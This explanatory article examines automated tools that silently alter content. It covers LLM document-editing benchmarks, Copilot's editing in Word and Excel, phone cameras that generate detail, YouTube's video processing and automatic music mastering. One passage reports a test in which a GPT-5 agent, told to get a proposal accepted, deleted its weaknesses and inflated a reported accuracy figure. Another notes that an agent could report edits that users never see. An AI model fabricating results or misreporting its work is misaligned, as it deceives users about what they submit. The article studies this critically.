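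The next pair of instructions starts from the returned ledger, including any errors. After ten of these round trips, the model has carried out 20 instructions, which the researchers call interactions.

The test covers 52 kinds of professional document, including computer code, crystal structures, family trees, sheet music and recipes. The starting documents are all real ones from the web, each between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The model also receives several related files that it does not need. Laban and colleagues ran the test on 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot.

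The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document to compare the last version with the first. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing 200 grams to 800 lowers it sharply. The researchers also tried general similarity measures, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge, and found that these missed many such differences.

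The method probably misses some errors. If a model puts a travel expense in the wrong file when it splits the ledger, the entry can still end up in the right place when the files are merged. A model could also score perfectly by doing nothing, so the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits. Most of the changes the test catches are silent and unrequested, but they are not judgment calls in the strict sense, because no sensible person would want results like four times the butter.

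### What the models lost

After 20 interactions, the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost an average of 25% of the content, compared with an average of 50% across all 19 models. The table shows the scores of six models and how much content would have remained if each had kept losing it at the rate of its first round trip.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Ten round trips at a constant rate | Measured after ten |
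|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 1% | 14.7% |

At a constant rate of loss, Gemini 3.1 Pro would keep 72% after ten round trips (0.968^10). Every model in the table, including Gemini, lost less than a constant rate predicts. One likely reason is that some documents are much easier than others. Suppose half of them came through every round trip intact and the other half kept 93.6% each time. The average would be 96.8% after one round trip, as it was for Gemini, but 76% after ten. Also, most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips repeated earlier edits, and there may be less left for a repeated edit to damage.

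When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four of OpenAI's models, all four kept losing content, and GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7%.

Individual runs declined less smoothly than these averages. A model would often return the document almost perfectly for several round trips, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least ten points account for about 80% of the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a drop in 6.5% of runs on the first round trip, and in 38.1% of runs by the tenth. Someone who stops checking because the first few edits are good would therefore miss most of the failures.

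Weaker models mostly delete content, while the strongest ones mostly keep it but introduce errors. Missing pages are fairly easy to notice, but a wrong figure in a file of the right length is much harder to find, which is also why the scanner errors went unnoticed for eight years.

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions, the study's threshold for calling a model ready for a kind of document. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold for 11 of the 52 kinds, more than any other model. The models generally did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more damage than local edits.

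Scores were also lower for longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended at 91% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 60% with those of about 10,000. Removing unneeded files raised the final scores of the four models tested by about 3 to 8 points. Scores were far lower for image editing than for text. None of the nine image models scored above 65% after one round trip, and the best finished at about 30%.

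### Did tools help?

Laban and colleagues gave four of OpenAI's models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse than without the tools, by about six points on average after 20 interactions, even though a model that can run a search-and-replace command can avoid writing out, and so miscopying, the other 4,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

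The logs partly explain this. The models typically made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and read two to five times as much text, which tends to lower accuracy. They also often wrote files out themselves instead of using code. GPT-4.1 edited by running code in only 10% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 45%. The researchers left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so code had less chance to help than it would in some real office work.

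Laban and colleagues said in the paper that they had not used an optimised agent system. In May 2026, after the paper had attracted wide attention, they published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* with Microsoft Research. They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It does not measure whether a model completed its task or whether users were satisfied, and they did not want people to read it as evidence that AI lacks practical value. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python.

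The clarification also says that commercial products can reduce the damage through checking steps and specialised tools. This is plausible because a program can compare two versions of a file and flag every difference outside the passage the user wanted changed. But the post gives no figures for how much these measures help, so customers cannot use it to judge how well a particular product would do.

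### Later tests on Office files

Newer models would probably do better on DELEGATE-52. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the score rose from 14.7% with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% with the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 test later systems, but on single tasks instead of ten round trips. Both use agents that work on actual Office files and can change one part of a file without retyping the rest.

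In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six coding agents to correct the formatting of one object in a Word document, such as a heading, table or picture, and checked whether the rest of the file stayed the same. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, left the rest unchanged in 90.6% of attempts. OpenAI's Codex did so in 62.7% with GPT-5.5 and 55.7% with GPT-5.4. The unwanted changes included altered text and formatting that spread to unrelated objects. A single small difference counts as a failure, so these figures measure how often the agents made unwanted changes, not how serious the changes were.

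A Word file is a compressed folder of text files in a format called XML. Some attempts failed because the agent unpacked the folder, edited the XML directly and repacked it. Word might then refuse to open the file or silently discard the edits. If it discarded them, the agent could report a change that the user would never see.

Nine people who did the same tasks by hand got all the required formatting right 42.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the best agent. The people's errors came mostly from overlooking some of the properties that needed changing. Ding and colleagues don't report how often people disturbed the rest of the document, so it is hard to say whether 90.6% is better or worse than a careful colleague would manage.

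In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested Codex, labelled as running a GPT-6 model, and the Chinese assistants WorkBuddy and Doubao on 170 editing tasks. Codex made every requested change correctly in the 50 easiest tasks, but it failed eight of them because the spreadsheet it returned showed a worksheet that had been hidden in the original. This would be harmless in many offices, but if the workbook were about to go to a client, it could reveal data the owner meant to hide.

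In a harder task, WorkBuddy produced a spreadsheet with the correct numbers, but one of them no longer updated when the source data changed. According to the person who ran the test, the tool had replaced the formula for an average with its result. In another task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as instructed, but also dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

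None of the three products passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, but a file had to pass every check, and some checks were too strict. In one task of medium difficulty, the checking program rejected a Codex chart for using the exact approved value instead of the rounded one in the answer key. The hidden worksheet is stronger evidence because Wu and Wu opened the files and compared them.

### A proposal with better results

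In these examples, the software changed something outside the request, but an agent can also do damage while trying to do what the user asked. In a test from *Just Do It!?*, an agent running on GPT-5 received an ambiguous instruction to make sure that a proposal would be accepted. It deleted the section on the proposal's weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have corrected the grammar or improved the style.

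The instruction gave a goal but did not say how to reach it. Removing the weaknesses and raising the accuracy figure would both serve that goal by making acceptance more likely. A human assistant would know that the applicant did not want to submit invented results. The applicant, whose name is on the proposal, would also bear the consequences and might not reread a number that was right in the last draft.

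This was one test, and the researchers designed it to tempt the agent. They kept only tasks that reliably produced such behaviour in trial runs, so their rates do not apply to ordinary office work. Across the 30 tasks with ambiguous instructions, GPT-5 set out to act on a harmful assumption in 86.6% of cases and carried it through in 50%. When the researchers added an instruction to reflect on safety, context and feasibility before each step, GPT-5 set out to act on a harmful assumption less often (73.3%) but carried it through about as often (53.3%).

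### How Copilot edits Word and Excel files

Many office workers now have an AI editor in their documents without having looked for one. In February, Microsoft's product notice *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026) announced that the ordinary Copilot chat in Word could now change the document directly. On 22 April, Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) announced that direct editing was now the default in all three programs for customers with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Premium subscriptions.

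Microsoft justified the change by citing progress in the models, which it said now handle edits with several steps "reliably without losing your intent" (quoted in Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features*). The DELEGATE-52 paper came out of Microsoft the same month. It did not test Copilot, so it doesn't contradict that claim, but it shows that reliability over a few edits is a poor predictor of reliability over many.

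Microsoft describes Copilot's changes as fully reviewable and reversible. *Edit with Copilot in Word* advises care with sensitive or shared files, because Copilot changes the document directly, and points users to the undo command and earlier versions of the file. Copilot must ask first in one case, when the document is shared and Copilot is using Work IQ, a feature that draws on the user's other files, meetings and chats. It then shows the proposed changes in the chat and waits for confirmation, which Microsoft says is because private material could otherwise reach the user's collaborators. Users who want no edits can choose a "Chat only" setting, according to *Welcome to Copilot in Word*.

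Undo and earlier versions help a user who already suspects that something is wrong. To find unrequested changes in a long document, a user needs them marked, as Word's Track Changes does. Microsoft's support answer *Word and Copilot* describes an earlier stage at which Copilot could not turn on Track Changes, so its edits were tracked only if the user had already turned it on. When Copilot rewrote a paragraph, it could also remove a colleague's comments on it, including any objection to the text being replaced.

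An update that Microsoft scheduled for general release in June and July 2026 addressed both problems. Copilot can now read, add and reply to comments, and it can track its edits word by word. Microsoft says that changes are "visible by default" and that users can now easily turn on Track Changes from Copilot. But a change can be visible as Copilot makes it and still leave no record, so if users have to turn tracking on, edits will be recorded only when someone remembers to do that.

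For Excel, Windows Report's *Microsoft announces wave 3 of 365 Copilot with agentic AI* repeats the assurance that edits are transparent, reviewable and reversible. Spreadsheets are harder to review than letters, though, because much of their content is out of sight. If a tool replaced a formula with its current result, as WorkBuddy apparently did, the cell would still show the same number, and a user who looked only at the grid would not see the change. In its April announcement, Microsoft said the improvements it still planned included easier previews and clearer explanations of what Copilot changed and why.

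## Phone cameras that add detail to photographs

A phone makes most of its changes to a photograph before it saves the file, so the photographer often has no earlier version to compare it with, unlike someone who lets Copilot edit a letter. Memory is often not enough to check the photograph either, because few people remember details as small as roof tiles, and people often zoom in on things they couldn't see clearly.

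### From the shutter to the file

Phones process photographs heavily because a thin phone collects little light. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Google and York University, gives the size of a typical phone sensor as about 5 by 4 millimetres. Many larger cameras have sensors of 36 by 24 millimetres, over 40 times the area. With so little light, the raw picture is full of noise, random variations in brightness that were not in the scene. The phone makes up for this with a sequence of processing steps. The order varies between makers, and not every phone has every step.

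| Step | What the phone does | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Combines several frames taken in quick succession | Whether two frames differ because of noise or because something moved |
| Filling in colour | Estimates the colour values that the sensor did not record | Where one object ends and the next begins |
| White balance | Removes the tint of the light | Whether a wall is orange, or white at sunset |
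| Scene recognition | Works out what the picture shows | Whether a bright disc is the moon |
| Colour and tone | Adjusts colours and squeezes the range of brightness | How vivid a sky should be, and which shadows can go dark |
| Noise removal | Smooths out small variations | Whether a speckle is noise or texture |
| Detail enhancement | Sharpens edges and, on some phones, generates detail | What the missing detail looked like |

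While the camera app is open, the phone keeps recording frames and discards the oldest. When the user presses the shutter, the phone picks a frame close to that moment, aligns the others with it and combines them. Averaging nine frames of a still scene cuts the noise to a third, since noise falls with the square root of the number of frames. But if a child waves during those frames, plain averaging produces a ghostly second arm. Google's HDR+ method, which merges two to eight frames, therefore compares them in small tiles. The more a tile differs from the chosen frame, beyond what noise would explain, the less it contributes to the result.

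Each point on a phone camera's sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it records only one colour value, and the phone estimates the other two from neighbouring points. Delbracio and colleagues joke that many phone owners would be alarmed to learn that "2/3 of their image is made up".

Colour choices are partly a matter of taste. Makers employ experts with a "golden eye" to tune the tables that turn measured colours into attractive ones, and some sell the same camera with different tuning in different regions. Cameras sold in Asia and South America often take slightly more vivid pictures than those sold in Europe and North America.

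Some phones now also choose which moments become photographs. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) describes Magic Capture, a mode that picks still photographs from a video the user films, favouring smiling faces, interesting colours and moments of action. The user asks for this judgment call and can easily check it, because the phone also keeps the video.

### Noise or texture

A phone has to remove enough noise to avoid a speckled picture, but not so much that the picture blurs. Many filters replace each point with an average of similar points nearby. In a simple version, a neighbour's weight in the average is exp(−d²/2h²), where d is its difference in brightness from the original point and h depends on the expected amount of noise. The original point has a weight of 1.

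Suppose two neighbouring points on a brick wall have brightness values of 100 and 104. If the filter's smoothing parameter h is 5, each point gives the other a weight of 0.73, and the filter changes their values to 101.7 and 102.3, which nearly erases the difference. If h is 1, the weight is 0.0003 and the values barely change. The stronger smoothing is better if the difference came from the sensor but worse if it came from the brick, and the two brightness values aren't enough to tell which.

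Phone makers differ in how much texture their image processing preserves. In Android Central's *Google Pixel 11 Pro camera review*, photographs of bricks from an iPhone 17 Pro Max and a Pixel 11 Pro looked nearly identical at normal size. When enlarged, the Pixel's photograph still showed the texture of the bricks, while the iPhone's noise removal had erased it. The reviewer preferred the Pixel's version, but someone photographing a document or a face in poor light might prefer the smoother one.

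### YouTube's cleaned-up Shorts

In 2025, YouTube applied this kind of processing to videos that creators had already finished. Rene Ritchie, the company's liaison with creators, described an experiment that used machine learning to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity" and compared it to what a modern phone does when recording (SiliconANGLE, 2025). PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent* reports complaints going back to at least June, so the processing ran for about two months before YouTube explained it.

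YouTube's changes to the videos were small. Ynetnews' *YouTube secretly tests AI video retouching without creators’ consent* lists sharper folds in shirts, smoother or more highlighted skin and slightly altered ears. Rick Beato thought he was imagining it when his hair looked odd and he seemed to be wearing makeup. The affected channels also included Vlogbrothers and Rhett & Link (Tubefilter, 2025).

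Ritchie's comparison with a phone fairly describes the technique, but a phone's owner can see the processed picture before deciding whether to publish it. YouTube changed videos after their creators had made that decision. Tubefilter points out that YouTube has always rescaled and compressed videos so that they play on different screens, and creators expect that, but they don't expect the platform to revise how a video looks.

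Noise can't be defined by measurement alone, because grain can be deliberate. Mr. Bravo gives his videos the grain of old VHS tape, and he complained that YouTube's processing had stripped it out. Noise filters are designed to remove that kind of random variation. Rhett Shull worried that viewers who saw the processed Shorts might conclude that the creators had generated them with AI. That would damage a creator's reputation even if every viewer liked the sharper picture. YouTube later offered an opt-out, but the processing stayed on for everyone who did nothing.

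### Samsung's moon photographs

Removing noise mostly takes something away from a picture. Samsung's moon photographs raised the question of what a phone may put in. Samsung introduced a 100x zoom, which it called Space Zoom, with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020, and it promoted its phones' ability to photograph the moon. In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos published a test of how much of that ability came from the lens. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) and Wccftech's *Samsung’s Moon Shots Using The Company’s ‘Space Zoom’ Technology Are Fake* describe the steps:

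1. The user downloaded a sharp picture of the moon and shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels.
2. They blurred it until the surface detail was gone.
3. They enlarged the blurred picture fourfold and displayed it on a computer monitor.
4. They turned off the lights, went to the other end of the room, zoomed in with the Samsung phone and photographed the monitor.

The phone's photograph contained surface detail that the picture on the monitor lacked. If the moon filled the small image, each pixel covered about 20 kilometres of lunar surface, so a large crater such as Tycho, about 85 kilometres across, was only four pixels wide even before the blurring.

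The test is persuasive because the experimenter photographed a monitor in a dark room and knew exactly what there was to capture. In a photograph of the real moon, any crater might have come through the lens. A 2021 test by the magazine Input had found that AI was crucial to Samsung's moon shots but that the phone was really capturing the moon, according to 9to5Google. Both findings can be true, since a phone can record the real moon and still add detail to the image.

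According to Samsung's own published account, a feature called Scene Optimiser has been able to recognise the moon since the Galaxy S21 series, using a neural network trained on the moon's shapes from full to crescent. It doesn't recognise the moon when cloud obscures it. When it does recognise the moon, the camera combines more than ten frames into one image with less noise. A "detail enhancement engine", also based on deep learning, then removes the remaining noise and enhances the details. Users can switch Scene Optimiser off in the camera settings.

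Samsung also says the phone darkens the background to make the moon stand out, a change that drew much less attention than the craters. A moon photographed in the early evening therefore appears in a darker sky than the real one. Many photographers would make the same adjustment by hand, but someone who wanted to show what the evening looked like would not.

### Why the moon comes out sharp

Bayes' rule explains the craters, as it explained the corrections of "acress". Suppose a network is filling in one spot on the moon, and 99 in 100 of the moon pictures it learned from have a crater there. That spot would look much the same in the blurred test picture with or without a crater, so the prior determines the result, as it did for the smudged word, and the network draws a crater.

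Now suppose the phone gets a clearer view and records a smooth surface, which is 100 times as probable without a crater as with one. The odds in favour of the crater drop from 99:1 to roughly even, and a still clearer view would remove the crater from the photograph.

The moon suits this kind of filling-in unusually well. It always turns nearly the same face towards the Earth, so photographs of it look much alike, and the software's prior about its appearance is strong and usually right. When a user photographs the real moon, the craters that the phone adds are probably in the right places. A strong prior does worst with the unusual details of a scene, such as a distant aircraft crossing the moon, and those details are often the reason for taking the picture.

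During the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, the French website Frandroid compared four phones by photographing the sun through the same solar filter. Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography* reports that the Xiaomi 17 Ultra covered the sun with the texture of the moon's surface. Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra was among the better performers. Other Xiaomi owners posted similar pictures to the 17 Ultra's.

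Digital Camera World's *I can’t stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* explains that a solar filter turns the sun into a dark orange disc. Xiaomi's software mistook this disc for the moon and added lunar detail. In 2023, Xiaomi's "Supermoon" was a separate mode, but on the 17 Ultra it turned on automatically, so people got a moon without asking for one. Users who turned the mode off got normal eclipse pictures again. They had noticed the fault at once because the sun has no craters, whereas a wrong crater on the moon would have gone unnoticed.

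### "No overlay" and "never captured"

Samsung denied that its Moon photos were fake, telling PetaPixel that its process "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo" (PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*). Critics complained that the craters in the test did not come from the camera.

Both can be true, because a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, its weights, and can draw a convincing moon without a moon photograph on file. Samsung's denial rules out the crudest method, pasting in a stock picture, but leaves open how much of the detail the network supplied. For a user who wants to know whether the camera captured the crater, it makes little difference whether the missing information was stored as a picture or as weights.

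A better defence of Samsung is that all digital photography involves guesswork. TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake* argues that even an unprocessed digital photograph is a fabrication of some kind, because the camera estimates most of the colour values. On this view, the moon shots are more artificial than most photographs, but no clear line separates them from the rest. Treccani's *A noise-free moon* describes how noise removal gradually expanded. It started with the camera's technical faults, later included the red eyes that a flash causes, and now extends to the surface of the moon.

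But the steps differ in where their information comes from. A camera estimates a missing green value from the green values beside it, which light from the same scene produced. Merging uses frames from the same few moments. The moon feature appears to draw on pictures of the moon that other people took at other times. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because the experts' colour tables and any trained noise filter also rely on expectations from outside the scene. Still, it suggests a practical test, which is to change the scene and see whether the picture changes too. When the Reddit user removed the craters, the phone's picture still had them.

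Samsung treated the result as the phone mistaking an image of the moon for the real one, and promised to reduce such confusion. A phone that could tell a monitor from the sky would no longer add detail to the test image, but it would still process photographs of the real moon in the same way.

### Zoom that generates the missing detail

Samsung described its processing of moon photos as bringing out detail, while Google advertises creating new detail, in photos of ordinary subjects as well as famous ones. Google's Pro Zoom feature, launched in 2025 on the Pixel 10 Pro as Pro Res Zoom, raised the company's maximum zoom from 30x to 100x. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) describes an extension to 120x. Pro Zoom runs a diffusion model, the type of network used in many AI image generators, on the phone itself.

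Google is open about what this does. Its *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* explains that the model uses the shapes and colours the camera recorded to extrapolate details that the sensor "couldn't physically capture on its own". Google's sales page, *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom*, describes the feature as "intelligently creating" photographs, not just enhancing them.

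*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath et al., 2026), a paper from the University of Toronto and Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, traces the invented detail to how makers train the models. One method scores a network on how close each pixel is to the true image. If a blurred letter could be an "i" or an "l", the safest output under that score is something in between, so the letter stays blurry. The other method also rewards output that looks like a real, sharp photograph. A smudge halfway between two letters doesn't look real, so the network produces one of the letters instead.

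As with the Xerox scans, that choice removes the blur that users relied on as a sign to read carefully. In one of Masud and colleagues' examples, sharpening a distant line of print changed "mail" to "mall". In another, the characters "GQB" on a licence plate became "608". Low-light enhancement made a picture of a QR code more attractive but left the code unreadable. In other examples, a face's gaze and teeth changed, and a person's brown eyes turned green.

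These are selected examples, and Masud and colleagues did not measure how often a phone makes such errors. They used published research models because phone makers don't release the intermediate images from their cameras. They consider most invented content, such as crisper edges and textures, harmless. They expect the risk to grow as the user zooms in further, because each real measurement then covers more of the picture.

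Reviews of the Pixel phones fit that account. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared the Pixel 10 Pro XL's moon with the view through a $2,000 telescope and found many of the craters convincing but not entirely accurate. Android Authority published a 100x picture of a passenger jet with very thin wings and an engine that wasn't attached to its wing. At 120x, Android Central's reviewer found that an Honor phone drew a better roof, while the Pixel 11 Pro drew better details elsewhere on the same building. A photographer with only one of the phones would have had no reason to doubt any part of its picture.

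Google doesn't apply Pro Zoom's generative model to people, and this was still true on the Pixel 11 Pro, according to PetaPixel. The rule avoids altered faces like those Masud and colleagues reported. No similar rule covers text, where a changed letter can do as much harm as a changed face.

Phone designs differ in how clearly they tell users about generated detail. Simons and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung could follow Pixel's Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer*, write that Pixel users have to enable Pro Zoom before taking a picture, whereas Google's sales page describes it as part of pinching the screen to zoom. Their article is about an unreleased Samsung feature, which they found in test software. Users could choose to apply it to photographs already in the gallery, and its settings page includes the warning "AI-generated details may differ from the actual scene." If Samsung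 releases it in that form, photographers will have a choice and a warning that the 2023 moon shots didn't offer at the time of shooting, though people who later receive the picture won't see the settings page.

### Getting the earlier picture back

Masud and colleagues propose a way to undo the enhancement. When the phone takes a photograph, it would train a tiny neural network to turn the enhanced picture back into the version from just before the generative step. The phone would store the network in the photo file, where it takes up 180 kilobytes whatever the size of the picture. Anyone with the file could then run the network to see the earlier version.

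In their tests, this worked better than the obvious alternative of storing a compressed picture of the difference between the two versions. At about 180 kilobytes, the network scored 35.1 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the earlier version, compared with 27.4 for the difference picture. Higher is better, and each extra 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error. Training took about three seconds on a powerful data-centre chip. The researchers have not yet run it on a phone, and three seconds per photograph would be a noticeable delay even if a phone could match that speed.

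An earlier method by some of the same researchers stored a simple map of the pixels that the camera might have invented. The map shows a reader which letters to distrust, but not what the camera recorded there. The newer method estimates what the camera recorded, though "authentic" in the paper means only the picture before the last, generative step, when the phone has already merged frames and filled in colours.

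### What photo editors allow

News organisations had rules against altering photographs long before phones altered them. The Associated Press, the American news agency, forbids its photographers to add or remove elements but allows cropping and modest adjustments to tone and colour. In its code, the US National Press Photographers Association asks members to preserve the integrity of a picture's content and context.

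Both rules treat the camera's file as accurate and regulate later changes to it. That worked when cameras only measured light and adjusted colours. A reporter who photographs a distant sign with generative zoom and edits nothing could follow such a rule and still submit a picture with the wrong word on the sign. To serve the rule's purpose, an editor would have to ask about the camera's settings as well as the editing.

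World Press Photo, which runs a leading photojournalism contest, has in its recent rules allowed AI noise removal that doesn't significantly change the picture. It has banned AI enlargement tools such as Adobe's Super Resolution on the ground that they introduce new information. This division resembles the distinction between information from the scene and information from elsewhere. It is easier to apply to named products than to pictures, since an aggressive noise filter can also remove real texture, and a trained one can replace it with texture that only looks plausible.

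Noise removal is easier to check in professional software than in a phone. In Adobe Lightroom, a standard program for editing photographs, the photographer chooses the AI Denoise command, sets its strength and can compare the result with the original file. The change isn't silent, because the photographer asked for it. But the model still judges which specks are noise, and a photographer with 800 pictures from a football match is unlikely to check every detail of each one.

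Editors who doubt a picture may run it through software that detects AI-generated images. In-camera processing could confuse that software, because phones and image generators now use related neural networks. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested detectors on a million real phone photographs, but couldn't show whether heavier processing causes more false alarms, because all its heavily processed pictures came from phones of 2018 to 2020, before cameras began generating texture.

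### An enhanced video in court

The best-known court decision on AI enhancement concerns a video that a person enhanced deliberately. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting at a bar near Seattle. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone, and the original video was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show the jury an enhanced version. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* recounts that the defence's expert had sharpened the video with Topaz Labs software, and argued that the original had low resolution, motion blur and "blocky" edges. According to Gizmodo, the expert worked in creative video production and had never worked on a criminal case.

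The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side in earlier cases. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he testified that the software had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original frames contained, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. He also said it had changed the shapes and colours of objects.

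The changed shapes were a more serious finding than the number of new pixels, since the jury in a shooting case may need to know who was holding what, and where. Any program that enlarges a picture to sixteen times as many pixels has to compute at least fifteen of every sixteen. Ordinary enlargement does this by blending neighbouring pixels, which adds no new objects and leaves the picture soft.

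Washington courts apply the Frye test, under which a new scientific method is admissible only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Film-makers widely use Topaz's software, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that Judge McCullough held the relevant community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. The choice makes sense because an analyst needs a frame that shows only what the camera recorded, while a film-maker needs one that looks right. Topaz Labs said that it strongly advises against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

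McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The decision came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned one program whose workings outsiders could not review. The ruling also hurt the defence relatively little. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that both sides would argue from the original video.

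A phone that enhances a picture as it takes it may not keep the original. Masud and colleagues raise the case of a camera that invents a licence plate number, which then becomes evidence against the owner of the car with that number. Because nobody chose to enhance the picture, nobody would think to disclose it, and a lawyer would have to know how that phone model zooms in order to object. Their recovery method could help to expose the error, but its output would also come from a neural network, and under the reasoning in Puloka a court would first ask whether forensic analysts accept the method.

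## Automatic mastering of music

Musicians who send a song to an automatic mastering service still have the version they sent, so they can check what the software changed more easily than most phone photographers, who have no earlier version. It is harder to judge whether the changes were good, because mastering, the last step before a song's release, consists almost entirely of choices on which skilled people disagree.

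### What a mastering engineer decides

A mixing engineer combines the separate recordings of voices and instruments into one stereo track, called the mix. A mastering engineer then works on the mix as a whole. Koo, Paik and Lee (2022), in *End-to-End Music Remastering System Using Self-Supervised and Adversarial Training*, list what the engineer has to consider, including the musician's wishes, current taste, the rest of the album and the format. The main decisions concern:

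- Tonal balance, meaning how much bass, midrange and treble the song has. Engineers adjust it with an equaliser, which raises or lowers chosen ranges of pitch.
- Dynamic range, meaning how far the loud moments stand out from the quiet ones. A compressor reduces it by turning down whatever rises above a set level.
- Stereo width, meaning how far the sound spreads to the left and right.
- Loudness. A limiter keeps the peaks under a ceiling, so that the engineer can raise everything else.
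- Consistency, meaning whether the songs on an album sound as if they belong together.

Suppose a compressor has a threshold of −20 decibels and a ratio of 4 to 1. (Digital levels are measured down from 0, the largest value a file can hold.) A drum hit at −8 decibels is 12 above the threshold. The compressor reduces that 12 to 3, so the hit comes out at −17. A guitar at −25 passes unchanged. The gap between the two shrinks from 17 decibels to 8, and some listeners will enjoy the steadier sound while others will miss the louder drum.

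Taste also changes over time. Koo and colleagues give the example of a Queen record from 1980, which engineers have periodically remastered to suit later trends and formats.

### What the software does

An automatic system makes most of these decisions from measurements. Products differ in the details, but the work usually runs like this:

1. The software measures the track's loudness, peaks, stereo width and the energy in each range of pitch.
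2. It picks a target. This may be the typical tonal curve of a genre, a style that the user chose from a menu, or the measurements of another song.
3. It sets the equaliser to bring the track closer to the target curve.
4. It sets the compressor and often the stereo width.
5. It raises the level until the song reaches a target loudness, using a limiter to hold down the peaks.

The target chosen in the second step works like the prior in spelling correction. A singer with one acoustic guitar produces far less bass than a pop band. If the software compares the recording with a pop curve, it will treat the missing bass as a fault and raise the low end, which may mostly amplify the rumble of the room. An engineer would hear that the song has no bass instrument, or ask.

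### Measuring loudness

For the last step, most of the industry relies on one formula. It comes from ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), the current version of a standard called BS.1770 from the International Telecommunication Union. The method first filters the sound, to allow for the effect of the listener's head and to give deep bass less weight. It then works out the average power of each channel. For a stereo song:

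Loudness = −0.691 + 10 × log₁₀(left power + right power)

The unit is called LUFS by most engineers and LKFS in the standard. Because of the logarithm, doubling the power adds about 3 LUFS, and turning a song up by 1 decibel raises its loudness by 1 LUFS. The constant cancels a small boost from the filter.

The method also leaves out quiet passages. It divides the song into overlapping blocks of 0.4 seconds, drops any below −70 LUFS and averages the rest. Then it drops every block more than 10 units below that average and averages again. Suppose half of a song plays at −10 LUFS and the other half at −30. The first average is about −13, so the method drops everything below −23 and reports −10. If the quiet half played at −20 instead, it would count, and the song would measure −12.6.

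The formula grew out of listening tests at five sites, in which 97 people adjusted 96 recordings until each sounded as loud as a reference voice. An early single-channel version predicted their judgments with a correlation of 0.982. But the ITU describes the measurement as an estimate, and it seems to work less well for music with a wide dynamic range. In *Audio Loudness in Production, Mastering and Distribution*, a set of interviews by the Audio Engineering Society, mastering engineer Bob Katz points out that albums measuring −20 and −16 can sound about equally loud. In his experience, listeners judge loudness by the loudest moments.

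### A loud master on a streaming service

Streaming services adjust the volume of songs so that a playlist doesn't jump between loud and soft. Spotify normally plays songs at −14 LUFS. The table uses invented figures to show two masters of one song.

| | Dynamic master | Loud master |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness as delivered | −14 LUFS | −8 LUFS |
| Highest peak as delivered | −1 dB | −1 dB |
| Spotify's adjustment | None | 6 dB down |
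| Loudness as played | −14 LUFS | −14 LUFS |
| Highest peak as played | −1 dB | −7 dB |

Somebody raised the song by about 6 decibels to make the loud master. The highest peaks were already only 1 decibel below the maximum, so the limiter pushed them back down by the same amount. Spotify then turned the whole song down by 6 decibels. This returned the quieter parts to their original level but left the strongest drum hits at half their former height. According to Spotify's *Track not as loud as others?*, the dynamic track's peaks "may feel louder in contrast".

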